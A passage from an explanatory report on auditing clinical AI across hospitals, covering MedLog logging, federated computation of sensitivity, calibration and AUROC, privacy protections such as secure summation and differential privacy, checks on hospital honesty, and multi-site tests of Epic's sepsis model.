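An audit may not be able to recover the software's exact input from either data model. Both contain diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, but often only in their final version, and the software may have read an earlier one.

For example, a laboratory might report that the woman's platelet count is normal, then correct the result the next day to a dangerously low one. PCORnet tells its sites to keep only the corrected result. The auditor would see a low count, which makes bleeding more likely, and might conclude that the software had failed to account for it. PCORnet also prefers the final diagnosis when a hospital has several versions from one stay, and that diagnosis may describe something nobody knew when the software ran.

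Sites may also leave out some bedside monitor readings if there are too many to store. That is reasonable for most research, but it could make it impossible to reconstruct the input of an AI system that uses those readings.

The time of day can be missing too. In OMOP 5.4 the fields that combine date and time are optional, so if the software scored the woman on the day of her prescription, the database may not show whether the score or the prescription came first. PCORnet has separate fields for times, but sites leave them blank when the source is incomplete.

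These gaps are unsurprising in systems that serve research. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI* (2026) looked for every national network in the United States that combines patient-level health records, and found 23. They include federal, academic and commercial networks, and range from fewer than a million patients to more than 200 million. The paper found 34 studies that used the networks for machine learning or AI, but researchers had prospectively tested or put into clinical use only a small subset of the resulting models. It concluded that the networks currently serve mainly as research platforms rather than AI platforms.

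The scan covered models that researchers had developed with the networks, so it doesn't measure how well the networks would audit a commercial product. Still, it suggests that the networks have little practice in tracking any model once it enters routine care. It also found that models often need adjusting to each hospital, and that differences between hospitals persist even after they adopt a common data model.

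### A log of every use

Hospitals would therefore have to record most of the missing facts separately. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard for doing this. MedLog is modelled on syslog, a protocol that computers and network equipment use to report events to a central server.

MedLog creates one record each time a model runs. The record has nine fields, which in the bleeding example would contain the following:

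| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | When and where the software ran, and a unique number for the event |
| Model | The software's name and version |
| User | The doctor or automatic process that started it |
| Target | The patient |
| Inputs | The laboratory results and other data it read, or pointers to them |
| Internal artifacts | Optional technical details, such as the model's confidence |
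| Outputs | The score and any warning meant for the doctor |
| Outcomes | Whether the patient bled, which the hospital adds later |
| Feedback | The doctor's ratings or comments |

The record begins when the software starts, so the log includes runs that fail. A hospital with few resources can record only the header, model and outputs. An audit would also need the patient's identifier, so the site could match each score to the bleeds recorded in its common data model. The log then wouldn't have to contain outcomes.

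The output field doesn't prove that the doctor looked at the warning. Many record systems already keep audit logs of who opened what, which could give hospitals some evidence, and MedLog can include these logs.

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in four places. At the University Hospital of Bern, it recorded BEACON, a model that warns intensive care staff when a patient's circulation or breathing may fail. BEACON recalculates the risk every five minutes, so MedLog made 223,840 records for 212 patients in 114 days. Staff had complained about alarms that came just after admission, and the records showed that 16.5 per cent of all alarms came in the first hour. The hospital then stopped sending those alarms to doctors. An auditor comparing the months before and after this change would need to know about it, even though the model stayed the same.

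In the Bern log, the AUROC for circulatory failure was also higher for men (0.87) than for women (0.81). When the researchers divided the data into 18-day periods, the gap briefly jumped to 0.31, probably because some periods contained very few patients. Monitoring small groups over short periods will produce false alarms of this kind.

In New York, the Mount Sinai Health System logged almost three million predictions by a model from Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, about which patients would miss their appointments. The model was badly wrong about evening appointments. It predicted that 32 per cent of patients would miss them, and 59 per cent did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07 per cent of the predictions, so an overall accuracy figure would have hidden the problem. (One of the paper's authors works for Epic.)

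The other two pilots were small. In Ho Chi Minh City, MedLog recorded alerts about 15 tetanus patients, and clinicians commented on about a third of them. In San Diego, it recorded the use of a language model to fill in quality reports on sepsis care for 60 patients. Each pilot covered a different model at a single institution, so none tested whether hospitals could combine their logs to audit the same product.

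### Cost, liability and privacy

Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog would produce gigabytes to terabytes of data a day at each hospital. To save space, a hospital can store pointers to the model's input instead of copying it, as Bern did. But a pointer is useful to an auditor only if the hospital keeps the original value when it corrects a record.

A hospital can also log a sample of cases, and a random sample would be good enough for many audits. But if the hospital kept detailed records only of cases that already looked risky, an auditor couldn't use them to calculate how often the software went wrong, and might miss slow deterioration in ordinary cases. No hospital log would include a doctor's use of a chatbot on a personal phone.

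The proposal lists liability management among the benefits for hospitals, but their lawyers may have reservations. The log could protect a doctor who followed a reasonable recommendation, but it could also prove that a doctor dismissed a correct warning, or that managers had months of evidence that the software was missing bleeds. Price points out in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed now, and some hospitals may be reluctant to change that.

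Developers worry that thousands of matched inputs and outputs could help a competitor imitate a model, or could reveal something about the model's training data. Noori and colleagues recommend technical safeguards and agreements that forbid reverse engineering.

MedLog records can identify both patients and clinicians, so they need the same protection as health records. Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep the full log and share only totals or de-identified records. This arrangement would suit a federated network well.

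### Reading old outputs or running the model again

An auditor with a log can compare the software's outputs with what happened later, as Mount Sinai's study did. The vendor doesn't have to reveal how the model works, but the hospital must be able to record the model's outputs and version. MedLog can often do this without changes to the model, by intercepting the traffic between it and the hospital's other software. The main drawback is that a log only covers the period after recording starts. A hospital that starts in January can't audit the version it used in December unless that version's outputs survive somewhere else.

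Alternatively, the sites can run the model again on stored patient data. This requires more from the vendor, which must permit the test and either supply a working copy of the right version or run it for the auditor. Someone must also convert the stored data into the model's input format. But the auditor can then test the model at hospitals that never used it, or change one input to see how the output changes.

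Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care organisation, had a model that predicts which patients will need hospital care. In 2023 its monitoring system detected a change in the results of one blood test, caused by a new testing kit. Clalit reran the model on data from successive quarters, with and without a correction for the kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected results would have shifted the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for almost 10 per cent of patients, and by more than one percentage point for about 1 per cent. The change was small because the model didn't rely much on that test. Clalit ran the model on its own platform, but a hospital that rents a commercial product may have no copy to rerun.

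*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes a compromise for commercial devices. Health systems would periodically retest a device without seeing its code, and the manufacturer wouldn't see the patients' data. Retests would become less frequent if the device's outputs stayed stable. For devices that are unpredictable by design, the proposal adds monitoring based on clinical outcomes. The retests would suit a federated network, since the manufacturer could send the sites a sealed program much as PCORnet sends its queries.

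An auditor who reruns a language model may still get a different answer from the one the hospital used. The San Diego model answered each question seven times for each section of a patient's notes. Its answers agreed 95 per cent of the time on average, but on whether a note meant that the patient had already left hospital, they disagreed at least once for 37 per cent of the patients.

Reruns can also miss faults that appear only in messy live data. BEACON's developers knew that it might treat a recent blood test as a sign that doctors were worried. They found only a minor effect when they tested this on stored data, but the test excluded moments when certain measurements were missing. In the Bern log, the model's average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the last laboratory result got older, even among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. A doctor could easily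 have mistaken the falling score for a sign that the patient was improving. For an AI system already in use, a log is therefore better evidence of what patients experienced, though a rerun is more useful for finding out why.

Neither method needs access to the model's internal workings, but many methods for judging a single answer as it appears do. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all techniques for estimating a model's confidence in real time require its training data, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its intermediate calculations. Vendors of commercial products usually don't release these.

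Another way to check a commercial model is to train five other models for the same task and count how many agree with it. In a test on nearly 3,000 scans for bleeding in the brain, warnings based on disagreement helped to catch the commercial model's mistakes when it reported a bleed. When it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the benefit. The five models also need labelled scans for training, and they performed unequally across sex, age and racial groups. An auditor could use disagreement to choose which scans an expert should read again, but shouldn't count every disagreement as an error.

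### When a correct warning looks like a mistake

Even a complete log can mislead an auditor about a model that doctors act on. In an invented example, two hospitals use the same bleeding-risk software, each on 10,000 similar patients. At each hospital, the software flags 1,000 patients as high risk, of whom 200 would bleed on drug X. Of the 9,000 low-risk patients, 90 would bleed on the drug.

Doctors at the first hospital ignore the warnings. Doctors at the second switch 800 of the flagged patients to a safer drug, which prevents three-quarters of the bleeds those patients would have had.

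| | Warnings ignored | Warnings followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds among high-risk patients | 200 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 |
| Bleeds among low-risk patients | 90 of 9,000 | 90 of 9,000 |
| Share of warnings that seem correct | 20% | 8% |
| Share of all bleeds that the software flagged | 69% | 47% |

The software is equally accurate at both hospitals, and at the second it has helped to prevent 120 bleeds. In a simple audit, however, it would appear to work much worse there. If the developer then tried to correct the model with the second hospital's data, the model could learn that patients like these are at low risk of bleeding and stop flagging them.

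The auditor's original criterion, that no more than 1 per cent of low-risk patients should bleed, is more reliable. The rate is 1 per cent at both hospitals because the doctors treated low-risk patients the same way. But software that flagged almost everyone could pass this test, so the auditor would also have to limit the number of warnings. The criterion would also fail if a low score made doctors careless.

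Analysts could instead look only at flagged patients whose treatment didn't change. If the second hospital's doctors had chosen whom to switch at random, about 40 of the remaining 200 patients would bleed, which gives the correct 20 per cent. But doctors would probably switch the patients who seemed most at risk, so the rest would bleed less often. Weighting the patients, as in the Sentinel study of anticoagulants, can correct part of this bias, but analysts would need to know what each doctor did after the warning.

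A warning can bias the results in the opposite direction by changing who gets tested. In Bern, doctors ordered a test for lactate, a substance in the blood, within four hours of 74 per cent of BEACON's circulatory alarms, compared with 60 per cent of similar periods without an alarm. Noori and colleagues caution that the patient's decline might have prompted both the alarm and the test. The hospital's definition of circulatory failure includes a high lactate result, so if alarms do lead to more tests, they also lead doctors to record more failures and will seem more accurate than they are.

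An auditor can avoid part of this problem by monitoring things that treatment doesn't immediately affect, such as the model's inputs or the share of patients it flags. Clalit found the new testing kit this way. But a change in the inputs is only a reason to investigate, because the model may still work well.

The most reliable remedy is to hide some of the warnings. A hospital can first run the software without showing its scores to doctors, then compare the scores with what happens. Bern did this briefly before it let doctors see BEACON's alarms. It then began a randomised trial in which intensive care units alternate between periods with and without the alarms, to find out whether the alarms reduce deaths and organ failure.

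Running the software silently is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether it helps. Once good evidence shows that it prevents bleeds, withholding its warnings could harm patients. A network repeating such a test at many hospitals would also have to record who received the warnings, because PCORnet's table of trial participants deliberately leaves out which group each person was in.

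## How would sites compute the answer, and how far can it be trusted?

If several hospitals have kept the records an audit needs, including a log of what the AI reported and when, most of the calculation is counting and adding. The harder problems are that privacy rules can remove the small counts an auditor most wants, and that the auditor must largely trust the hospitals to report the rest accurately.

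### From a question to a result

Take an AI alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An audit of it could run like this:

1. The auditor fixes the question and the pass mark. For instance, the alert must catch at least half of the sepsis cases at every hospital, and a case counts as caught only if the alert came before a doctor ordered antibiotics.
2. The auditor tests the program on made-up records and publishes it, along with its definition of sepsis.
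3. Each hospital runs the program on its own data.
4. Each hospital reviews the results and returns counts.
5. The coordinating centre combines the counts and compares them with the pass mark.
6. The auditor investigates any hospital with unusual results.

An auditor who chose the pass mark after seeing the counts could make almost any product pass or fail. Without the rule about antibiotics, an alert that sounds after treatment has begun would count as a success.

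The network also needs to record what it did. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a proposal for a federated system in another disease, recommends recording every query, code version, output and decision about disclosure. If a developer disputed the sepsis result, both sides could trace how the auditor reached it.

### What the counts can measure

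At the first hospital (all the numbers are invented), 400 patients had sepsis and 4,400 did not. The software gave each patient a risk score and sounded an alert if the score was high. The hospital sorts the patients into three bins:

| Score | Sepsis | No sepsis | Average predicted risk | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 2,940 | 2% | 2% |
| Medium | 100 | 900 | 10% | 10% |
| High (alert) | 240 | 560 | 45% | 30% |

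Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the alert caught, which is 240 of 400, or 60 per cent. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were correct, which is 240 of 800, or 30 per cent. The coordinating centre can calculate both exactly for the whole network by adding up the hospitals' counts, as long as every hospital uses the same alert threshold.

Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. The software is well calibrated in the low and medium bins. In the high bin it predicted 360 cases but only 240 occurred, so a doctor who took the scores literally would overestimate the risk. *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM* (Schalk, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes how to check calibration across sites. For each bin, a site returns the number of patients, the number of cases and the sum of the predicted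 risks. Sites can also return the sum of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes (1 for sepsis, 0 for no sepsis). Dividing the network's total by the number of patients gives the Brier score, another common measure of accuracy.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) looks harder to calculate from totals. It depends on how often patients with sepsis score higher than patients without it, so an exact calculation compares every possible pair, including patients at different hospitals. Cormode and Markov (2022), in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers*, show that binned scores are enough. If "pos" is the number of patients with sepsis in a bin and "neg" the number without:

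AUROC = sum over all bins of [pos × (neg in lower bins + ½ neg in the same bin)] ÷ (total pos × total neg)

In the example, the calculation goes as follows:

- Low bin: 60 × (0 + 1,470) = 88,200
- Medium bin: 100 × (2,940 + 450) = 339,000
- High bin: 240 × (3,840 + 280) = 988,800

These add up to 1,416,000. There are 400 × 4,400 = 1,760,000 possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.80.

Three bins give only a rough figure, because nobody outside the hospital knows who scored higher within a bin. The formula assumes that the patients with sepsis scored higher in half of those comparisons. If they had scored higher in all of them, the AUROC would be 0.92, and if they had scored lower in all of them, it would be 0.69. More bins narrow the range. Cormode and Markov calculate that when the bins hold about equal numbers of patients, the error is at most 1 divided by twice the number of bins, so 50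 bins keep it within 0.01. When the scores are spread fairly smoothly, 100 bins reduce the error to roughly 0.0001.

However, fine bins conflict with small-cell suppression. A hospital with 100 sepsis cases would average two cases in each of 50 bins, and a rule against releasing counts below 11 would hide nearly all of those counts. The hospitals would have to use fewer bins or combine their counts before suppression. Even the finished ROC curve can be a risk, because researchers have recovered some of the underlying data from a published curve, in earlier work that Cormode and Markov cite.

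Adding the bins together also produces a statistic that compares patients with sepsis at one hospital with healthy patients at another, although no doctor has to choose between them. *FedScore* (2023), which tested a risk score at ten sites, instead reported the AUROC at each site, along with the average (0.763) and the spread. An auditor should do the same where the counts are large enough. None of these measures corrects for doctors who act on an alert and so change the outcome.

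### Four hospitals and one average

The audit covers four hospitals:

| Hospital | Sepsis cases | Caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Second | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Third | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Fourth | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 540 | 54% |

The pooled sensitivity of 54 per cent would meet a 50 per cent threshold, but the alert misses 70 per cent of the cases at the third hospital. Chance is very unlikely to explain that shortfall, because with 200 cases, a measured sensitivity of 30 per cent is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 24 to 37 per cent.

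Simple pooling treats the 1,000 patients as if they came from one big hospital, so the largest hospitals dominate the result. A random-effects analysis assumes that the alert's true sensitivity differs between hospitals, and estimates both the average and how much hospitals vary around it. The usual formula, which needs only the counts in the table, gives an average of 52 per cent here, with a standard deviation between hospitals of about 15 percentage points. Four hospitals are too few to measure that variation well, but the estimate still gives a fifth hospital reason not to expect 54 per cent.

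For an audit, the third hospital's result matters more than the average. A pass mark would catch the problem there only if it applied to every hospital, not just to the total.

The low result doesn't yet show that the AI is at fault. Suppose the third hospital started keeping its output log in July, and the program counted all 100 patients from the first half of the year as missed. The alert would then have caught 60 of the 100 patients the log covers, or 60 per cent, as at the other hospitals. The auditor could test this by asking for the same counts by month. Other possible causes include an older version of the software, a different alert threshold and a local habit of recording sepsis late. Checking each one requires another query or a look at some charts.

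### Recovering 14 out of 35

The auditor also wants to know whether the alert works for a minority group, which has only 35 of the 1,000 cases:

| Hospital | Cases in the group | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 5 |
| Second | 9 | 4 |
| Third | 8 | 2 |
| Fourth | 6 | 3 |
| All | 35 | 14 |

If each hospital withholds counts below 11, the auditor receives none of the counts of caught cases and only one of the four counts of cases. The auditor learns only that the first hospital had 12 cases and that the other numbers lie between 1 and 10, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 10 to 95 per cent. Yet the totals, 14 caught cases out of 35, are both large enough to release.

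If the hospitals are willing to send their true counts to the coordinating centre, the centre can add them up. If they don't want anyone else to see their small counts, they can use secure summation, which calculates the total without revealing what each hospital contributed.

*Secure and scalable deduplication of horizontally partitioned health data* describes a simple version, in which the hospitals pass a number around a ring. The first hospital thinks of a random number, say 731, adds its 5 caught cases and sends 736 to the second. The second adds 4 and sends on 740, the third makes it 742, and the fourth makes it 745 and returns it to the first. The first hospital subtracts 731 and announces the total, 14. (Real systems use much larger numbers and wrap around at a fixed limit, like a clock, so that the running total gives nothing away.)

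If the second and fourth hospitals in the ring compare their numbers, they can see that the total rose from 740 to 742 and work out that the third hospital caught 2 cases. In a stronger method, each hospital splits its count into random pieces, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others. Each hospital then adds up the pieces it holds and shares only that sum. The four sums add up to 14, but no single piece or sum reveals any hospital's count.

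*EasySMPC* (Wirth, Kussel and colleagues, 2022) presents a desktop program that does this by email, so hospitals don't have to open their networks to outsiders. In the paper's tests, 20 participants added up 10,000 variables in less than five minutes. An audit with fifty bins and a dozen subgroups would need far fewer variables.

No method of this kind can hide what can be worked out from the total. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's. If four take part, any three can combine their counts to work out the fourth's. *Secondary use of patient data within decentralized studies*, a German study of rare diseases, points out that the result itself can also be sensitive. Its sites masked counts below 5, which protected patients but made the findings harder to interpret.

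Whether the auditor can publish the 14 depends on the network's threshold and on whether it applies to each hospital or to the total:

| Rule | What the auditor can see or publish |
|---|---|
| Each hospital withholds tables with a count below 3 | The results of every hospital except the third |
| Each hospital withholds counts below 11 | Only that the first hospital had 12 cases |
| Only totals below 11 are withheld | 14 of 35 |
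| Only totals below 20 are withheld | 35 cases, but not the 14 |

The threshold of 3 is the default in DataSHIELD, open-source software for federated analysis (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025, *DataSHIELD*). It hides less than the other thresholds, but in this case it hides the worst hospital.

The threshold of 20 is N3C's. The auditor couldn't get around it by publishing the number of cases that the alert missed (21) or its sensitivity (40 per cent), because anyone who knew that there were 35 cases could use either figure to calculate that the alert caught 14. *N3C Results Download Policy* (Chute, Suver and colleagues, 2023) lets researchers appeal for a threshold of 10, though, if they explain the scientific need and the risk to patients, so the 14 might be published after an appeal. All of Us' *Data and Statistics Dissemination Policy* also sets the limit at 20 participants, with some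 exceptions.

Suppression can also hide how many patients a site leaves out. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024), which explains the rules for Medicare and Medicaid data, applies the limit of 11 to excluded patients too. A researcher who drops seven people at one step of a study must merge that step with another before publishing the numbers. But an auditor needs to know whether a hospital excluded seven inconvenient patients, so someone must be able to see the exact figure even if the public can't.

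The alert caught 14 of the group's 35 cases. With so few cases, its true sensitivity for the group could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 56 per cent, so it may or may not work worse for these patients. The auditor can still check whether the group does badly because more of its members go to the third hospital. If the alert had worked as well for the group as it did for all patients at each hospital, it would have caught about 19 of the 35, so the choice of hospital doesn't explain the gap. Each hospital can calculate its own share of that 19 (2.4 at the third) and contribute it through secure summation.

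### Secure computation in Chicago

*VaultDB* (Rogers, Adetoro and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of secure computation in a working research network. Three Chicago health systems used it to count patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The study covered about 600,000 people over three years. The hospitals applied the usual minimum of 11 patients to their combined counts, so a hospital with very few patients in a group could still contribute to the total.

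Adding up ready-made counts took about 5 to 15 seconds. The system could also recognise patients who had visited more than one hospital and count them once, without revealing their records to anyone. That took more computing but changed the results very little. In 2020 the simple sum was 173,922 women with high blood pressure. Counting each patient once and leaving out people with certain other conditions reduced it to 172,513.

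Duplicates can matter much more elsewhere. Yu and Weber (2020), in *Balancing Accuracy and Privacy in Federated Queries of Clinical Data Repositories*, simulated 100 hospitals whose patients each visited two on average, and adding up the hospitals' counts gave nearly double the true total. They propose that hospitals return a compact statistical summary instead of a count. Software turns each patient's details into a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and a patient gets the same number at every hospital. If the smallest number in a group is 0.01, the group probably has about 99 people. Counting a patient at two hospitals therefore doesn't change the smallest number across the network. One number gives a very poor estimate, but a summary with 128 values was usually within about 17 per cent of the true count, and one with 32,768 values was within 1 per cent. A sepsis audit could use this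 method to check whether transferred patients were inflating its totals.

Secure summation has a practical drawback in big networks. Yu and Weber point out that the form they tested gives no answer until every hospital has replied, and some hospitals usually don't. In Samayamuthu, Kravchenko and colleagues' (2026) *Estimating the incidence and risk factors of postpartum hemorrhage*, a study of heavy bleeding after childbirth, only eight of the 57 sites in a federated network answered every query. Sites can fail to reply because a database is down.

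Secure computation seems to require a lot of paperwork so far, though Rogers and colleagues hope it will make some data use agreements unnecessary. *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation* describes a pilot between hospitals in Munich and Rome that required a cooperation agreement, a revised study protocol, an amended ethics approval and every patient's written consent.

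If the hospitals use secure summation for every count, the auditor also loses the table that exposed the third hospital. A sensible audit would therefore ask for ordinary site-level counts where they are large enough and use secure summation only for small groups.

### When two safe totals expose one person

A minimum count doesn't protect patients from someone who can run several queries. Suppose the first hospital reports 400 patients with sepsis, and then reports that 399 of them were under 97. Both numbers are far above the minimum. But if a neighbour of one patient knows that she was the only person aged 97 or over treated at the hospital that year, the neighbour can work out that the patient had sepsis. A third query about missed cases could reveal whether the alert caught it.

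This is called differencing. An audit that publishes monthly running totals could easily do it by accident whenever a total rises by one.

The risk grows with what the attacker already knows. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) notes that in health studies, outsiders may have nearly complete knowledge of the population. Exact statistics can then show with certainty whether a particular person's record was in the data.

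One defence is to limit what analysts can ask. *A scalable, aggregated genotypic–phenotypic database for human disease variation* describes a public genetic database that returns nothing about groups of fewer than five people. It also sorts ages into five-year bands, so nobody could ask it for patients under 97. DataSHIELD lets analysts use only approved commands, which do not return a value for each patient, such as individual predictions. Yu and Weber report that PCORnet and ACT, a federated network for planning clinical trials, rely on agreements that require sites to monitor researchers' queries.

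Audits have an advantage here because the auditor fixes the main questions beforehand, so someone can check whether subtracting one table from another would expose patient information before any hospital runs the program. That protection weakens when the auditor follows up an odd result with new queries, so those queries need to be checked against everything already released.

None of these restrictions guarantees privacy. According to *Federated Time-to-Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD*, a malicious analyst might reconstruct some individual information through a long series of unusual calculations, although its authors know of no such attack. DataSHIELD records each session, so the hospitals could identify the culprit afterwards.

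Another defence is to add random noise to the answers. ACT changes each hospital's count by a random number between −10 and +10. In the sepsis audit, the noise from four hospitals would typically shift a total by about 10. This would move the overall sensitivity by only one percentage point. For the minority group, an error of 10 in the count of 14 caught cases would move the sensitivity by nearly 30 points, making the answer useless.

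Noise also fails to hide the true count if someone can repeat a query. Someone who sent the same query to ACT 100 times and averaged the replies would usually get within one of the true count. *Privacy Protection and Secondary Use of Health Data* therefore says that networks must detect and stop repeated queries.

Differential privacy is a more careful way to add noise. It sets a limit, usually called epsilon, on how much any one person's record can change the probability of each possible answer. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy and requires more noise. Cormode and Markov combine it with secure summation, so that each participant adds only a small part of the noise and nobody sees an exact total. With epsilon at 1, a count would be off by about 1 on average. The auditor would see something like 13 or 15 instead of 14, an error small enough to accept for the added privacy.

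For a fixed total epsilon, each answer becomes less accurate as the number of questions grows. If the network set a total epsilon of 1 for 20 overlapping questions and divided it equally, each answer would be off by about 20, which would again be too much error to audit the minority group. The auditor would have to limit the questions to the few subgroups that matter most or accept a weaker privacy guarantee.

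Noise can also make more complicated statistics less accurate. Schalk and colleagues calculated the AUROC from individual scores with noise added. In most of their simulations the result was within 0.01 of the true value, but they recommend extra checks for models whose scores change sharply when a patient's data change slightly, because those models need more noise. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, warn that using differential privacy in training can make a model's accuracy more unequal between groups of patients. Noise added during an audit could then make that inequality harder to detect.

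### Can the auditor believe the hospitals?

So far the hospitals have all told the truth. But the third hospital has good reason to hide a sensitivity of 30 per cent, and another might want a bad result to get out of a contract with the developer.

The third hospital could cheat in at least two ways. It could report that the alert caught 120 of the 200 cases instead of 60. Or it could leave out 100 of the missed cases and truthfully report that the alert caught 60 of the remaining 100. Either way, its reported sensitivity would be 60 per cent, the same as the others', so a search for outliers would find nothing. Honest mistakes can have the same effect, such as a faulty data transfer that loses the records of patients who died.

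Cryptography doesn't stop hospitals from entering false numbers. The Chicago pilot assumed that hospitals would follow the protocol, and even a perfect protocol adds up whatever numbers they enter. Secure summation makes lying easier, because nobody can see an individual hospital's count and question it.

An auditor could use several checks, which catch different problems:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
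|---|---|---|
| Signed code and results | A hospital that changes the program or edits its output | Records that someone removed or altered beforehand |
| Planted test cases | A program or database that loses or misreads records | A hospital that treats the test cases differently |
| Chart samples | False or wrongly coded cases | Patients who are not on the list the sample comes from |
| On-site inspection | Missing data, altered records and poor procedures | Problems at hospitals that nobody visits |
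| Public log of queries | An auditor who tries many versions and reports only one | False data at a hospital |

Signed code takes little effort to use once the network has set it up. A digital signature is a string of characters that stops matching a file if anyone changes the file, so the auditor can confirm that a hospital ran the published program and returned its actual output. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues built a system that keeps signed records of this kind and refuses to run a study whose approval has expired, and installed it at five institutions in Britain, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia (*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, 2026). Such protection is still unusual. Their earlier review found that 87 of 89 methods for training medical AI across institutions had no way to verify the identity of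 the computers taking part.

The auditor could plant test cases by inventing 50 patients with sepsis, 20 of whom the alert supposedly caught, and having the hospital load them into the research copy of its database. Fictional patients should never go into the system that doctors use. The hospital's counts should then rise by exactly 50 and 20. This is a good way to find accidental errors in converting the data, but a weak test of honesty, because the hospital knows which patients are new.

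Checking a sample of charts is a better way to expose a lie. If the third hospital claims 120 caught cases and half are false, the chance that ten randomly chosen charts all show genuine cases is less than one in 1,000. The reviewers should come from outside the hospital, and they need to see the original output log as well as the doctors' notes.

But reviewing those charts wouldn't reveal the 100 patients whom the hospital left out. To find them, the auditor needs a list that the hospital didn't prepare for the audit, such as insurers' claims for sepsis or the laboratory's record of blood tests for infection. An unusually low count is also a useful warning sign, so someone should ask why if a hospital that usually has 200 cases of sepsis a year reports 100.

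An inspector on site can compare the hospital's main record system with the research copy and watch the program run. This is the most thorough and most expensive check, and it requires the hospital's permission. The auditor doesn't need to visit every hospital, because visiting a few chosen at random, plus those with strange results, would mean that no hospital could be sure of avoiding a visit. At the hospitals not visited, signed code and a small chart sample would probably be enough to make a large deception risky.

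### A log that anyone can read

Hospitals also need some protection from a dishonest or careless auditor. An auditor who tried 20 definitions of sepsis and published only the one that made the alert look worst would mislead the public without altering any records.

OpenSAFELY, a British system for analysing patients' records, deals with this by making its queries public. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford developed it with the suppliers of family doctors' record systems. According to the Bennett Institute (2025), researchers write their code using dummy data, which software generates to resemble the structure of the real records. They submit the code, and OpenSAFELY runs it inside the secure data centres where the records already sit. The researchers see only tables, graphs and technical logs. Before any result leaves the secure environment, at least two trained people check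 that it doesn't reveal anything about an individual.

Researchers must make their code public once they share any results. This is safe because, as OpenSAFELY notes, they wrote the code without seeing the real data. An audit could instead require publication before the code runs.

OpenSAFELY's public log shows who ran each analysis, for which project, when, and whether it succeeded. OpenSAFELY says the log covers all activity involving real patient data and links to all the code. Request numbers had reached 26,291 by June 12, 2026, including internal tests and failed runs. If an auditor ran 20 versions of a sepsis query there and reported only one, the developer could find all 20 and ask about the other 19.

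The log can't be used to check whether the records are accurate. But OpenSAFELY does prevent family doctors' practices from editing their answers after seeing the question. The practices don't run the queries themselves, because the records are in data centres belonging to two software companies, TPP and EMIS. An American network could get similar protection if an independent organisation ran the auditor's program on the hospitals' data. That organisation would also have to be independent of the AI's developer, since a record-system supplier that also sold the alert would have reasons to want a good result.

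## What happened when deployed AI was tested across hospitals?

The sepsis alert in the invented audit resembles a real model that Epic, the supplier of health-record software, released in 2018. The model scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers have since tested it in many places, so it is one of the best-documented cases of an AI system whose performance varies between hospitals.

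### The first version of Epic's model

Epic told customers that its sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The best-known independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), measured 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 with sepsis. The alert would have sounded in 18 per cent of all stays, yet it missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. It correctly flagged only 183 patients whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, the group an alert should help most.

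Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Tuning the alert threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the AUROC, which doesn't depend on any single threshold.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the gap between Epic's results and everyone else's. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could rate a patient as high risk because a doctor already suspected an infection. Its evaluation relied on labels that weren't based on clinical criteria for sepsis. The model may also have transferred badly to new hospitals.

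In 2023 Lyons, Hofford and colleagues compared the model's performance across nine hospitals in one network. It tended to do worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other illnesses. A hospital therefore could not safely assume that results from another hospital in the network applied to its own patients.

Results from other tests varied even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside evaluations of the sepsis model's first version, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined tests of five Epic models, including ones that predict readmissions and missed appointments, and found that performance was lower and much more variable than Epic had reported. The data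 it needed from the nine-hospital study had to be requested from Lyons and colleagues.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different method, combining many small decision trees, and each customer can adjust it with its own past patients' records. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

Wong and colleagues tested this version at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Their study was close to a federated audit, but without a research network. Each site analyzed its own patients' data without sharing it, and the researchers compared the results. The four sites covered 227,091 hospital visits between August 2023 and March 2025, of which 7,401 involved sepsis.

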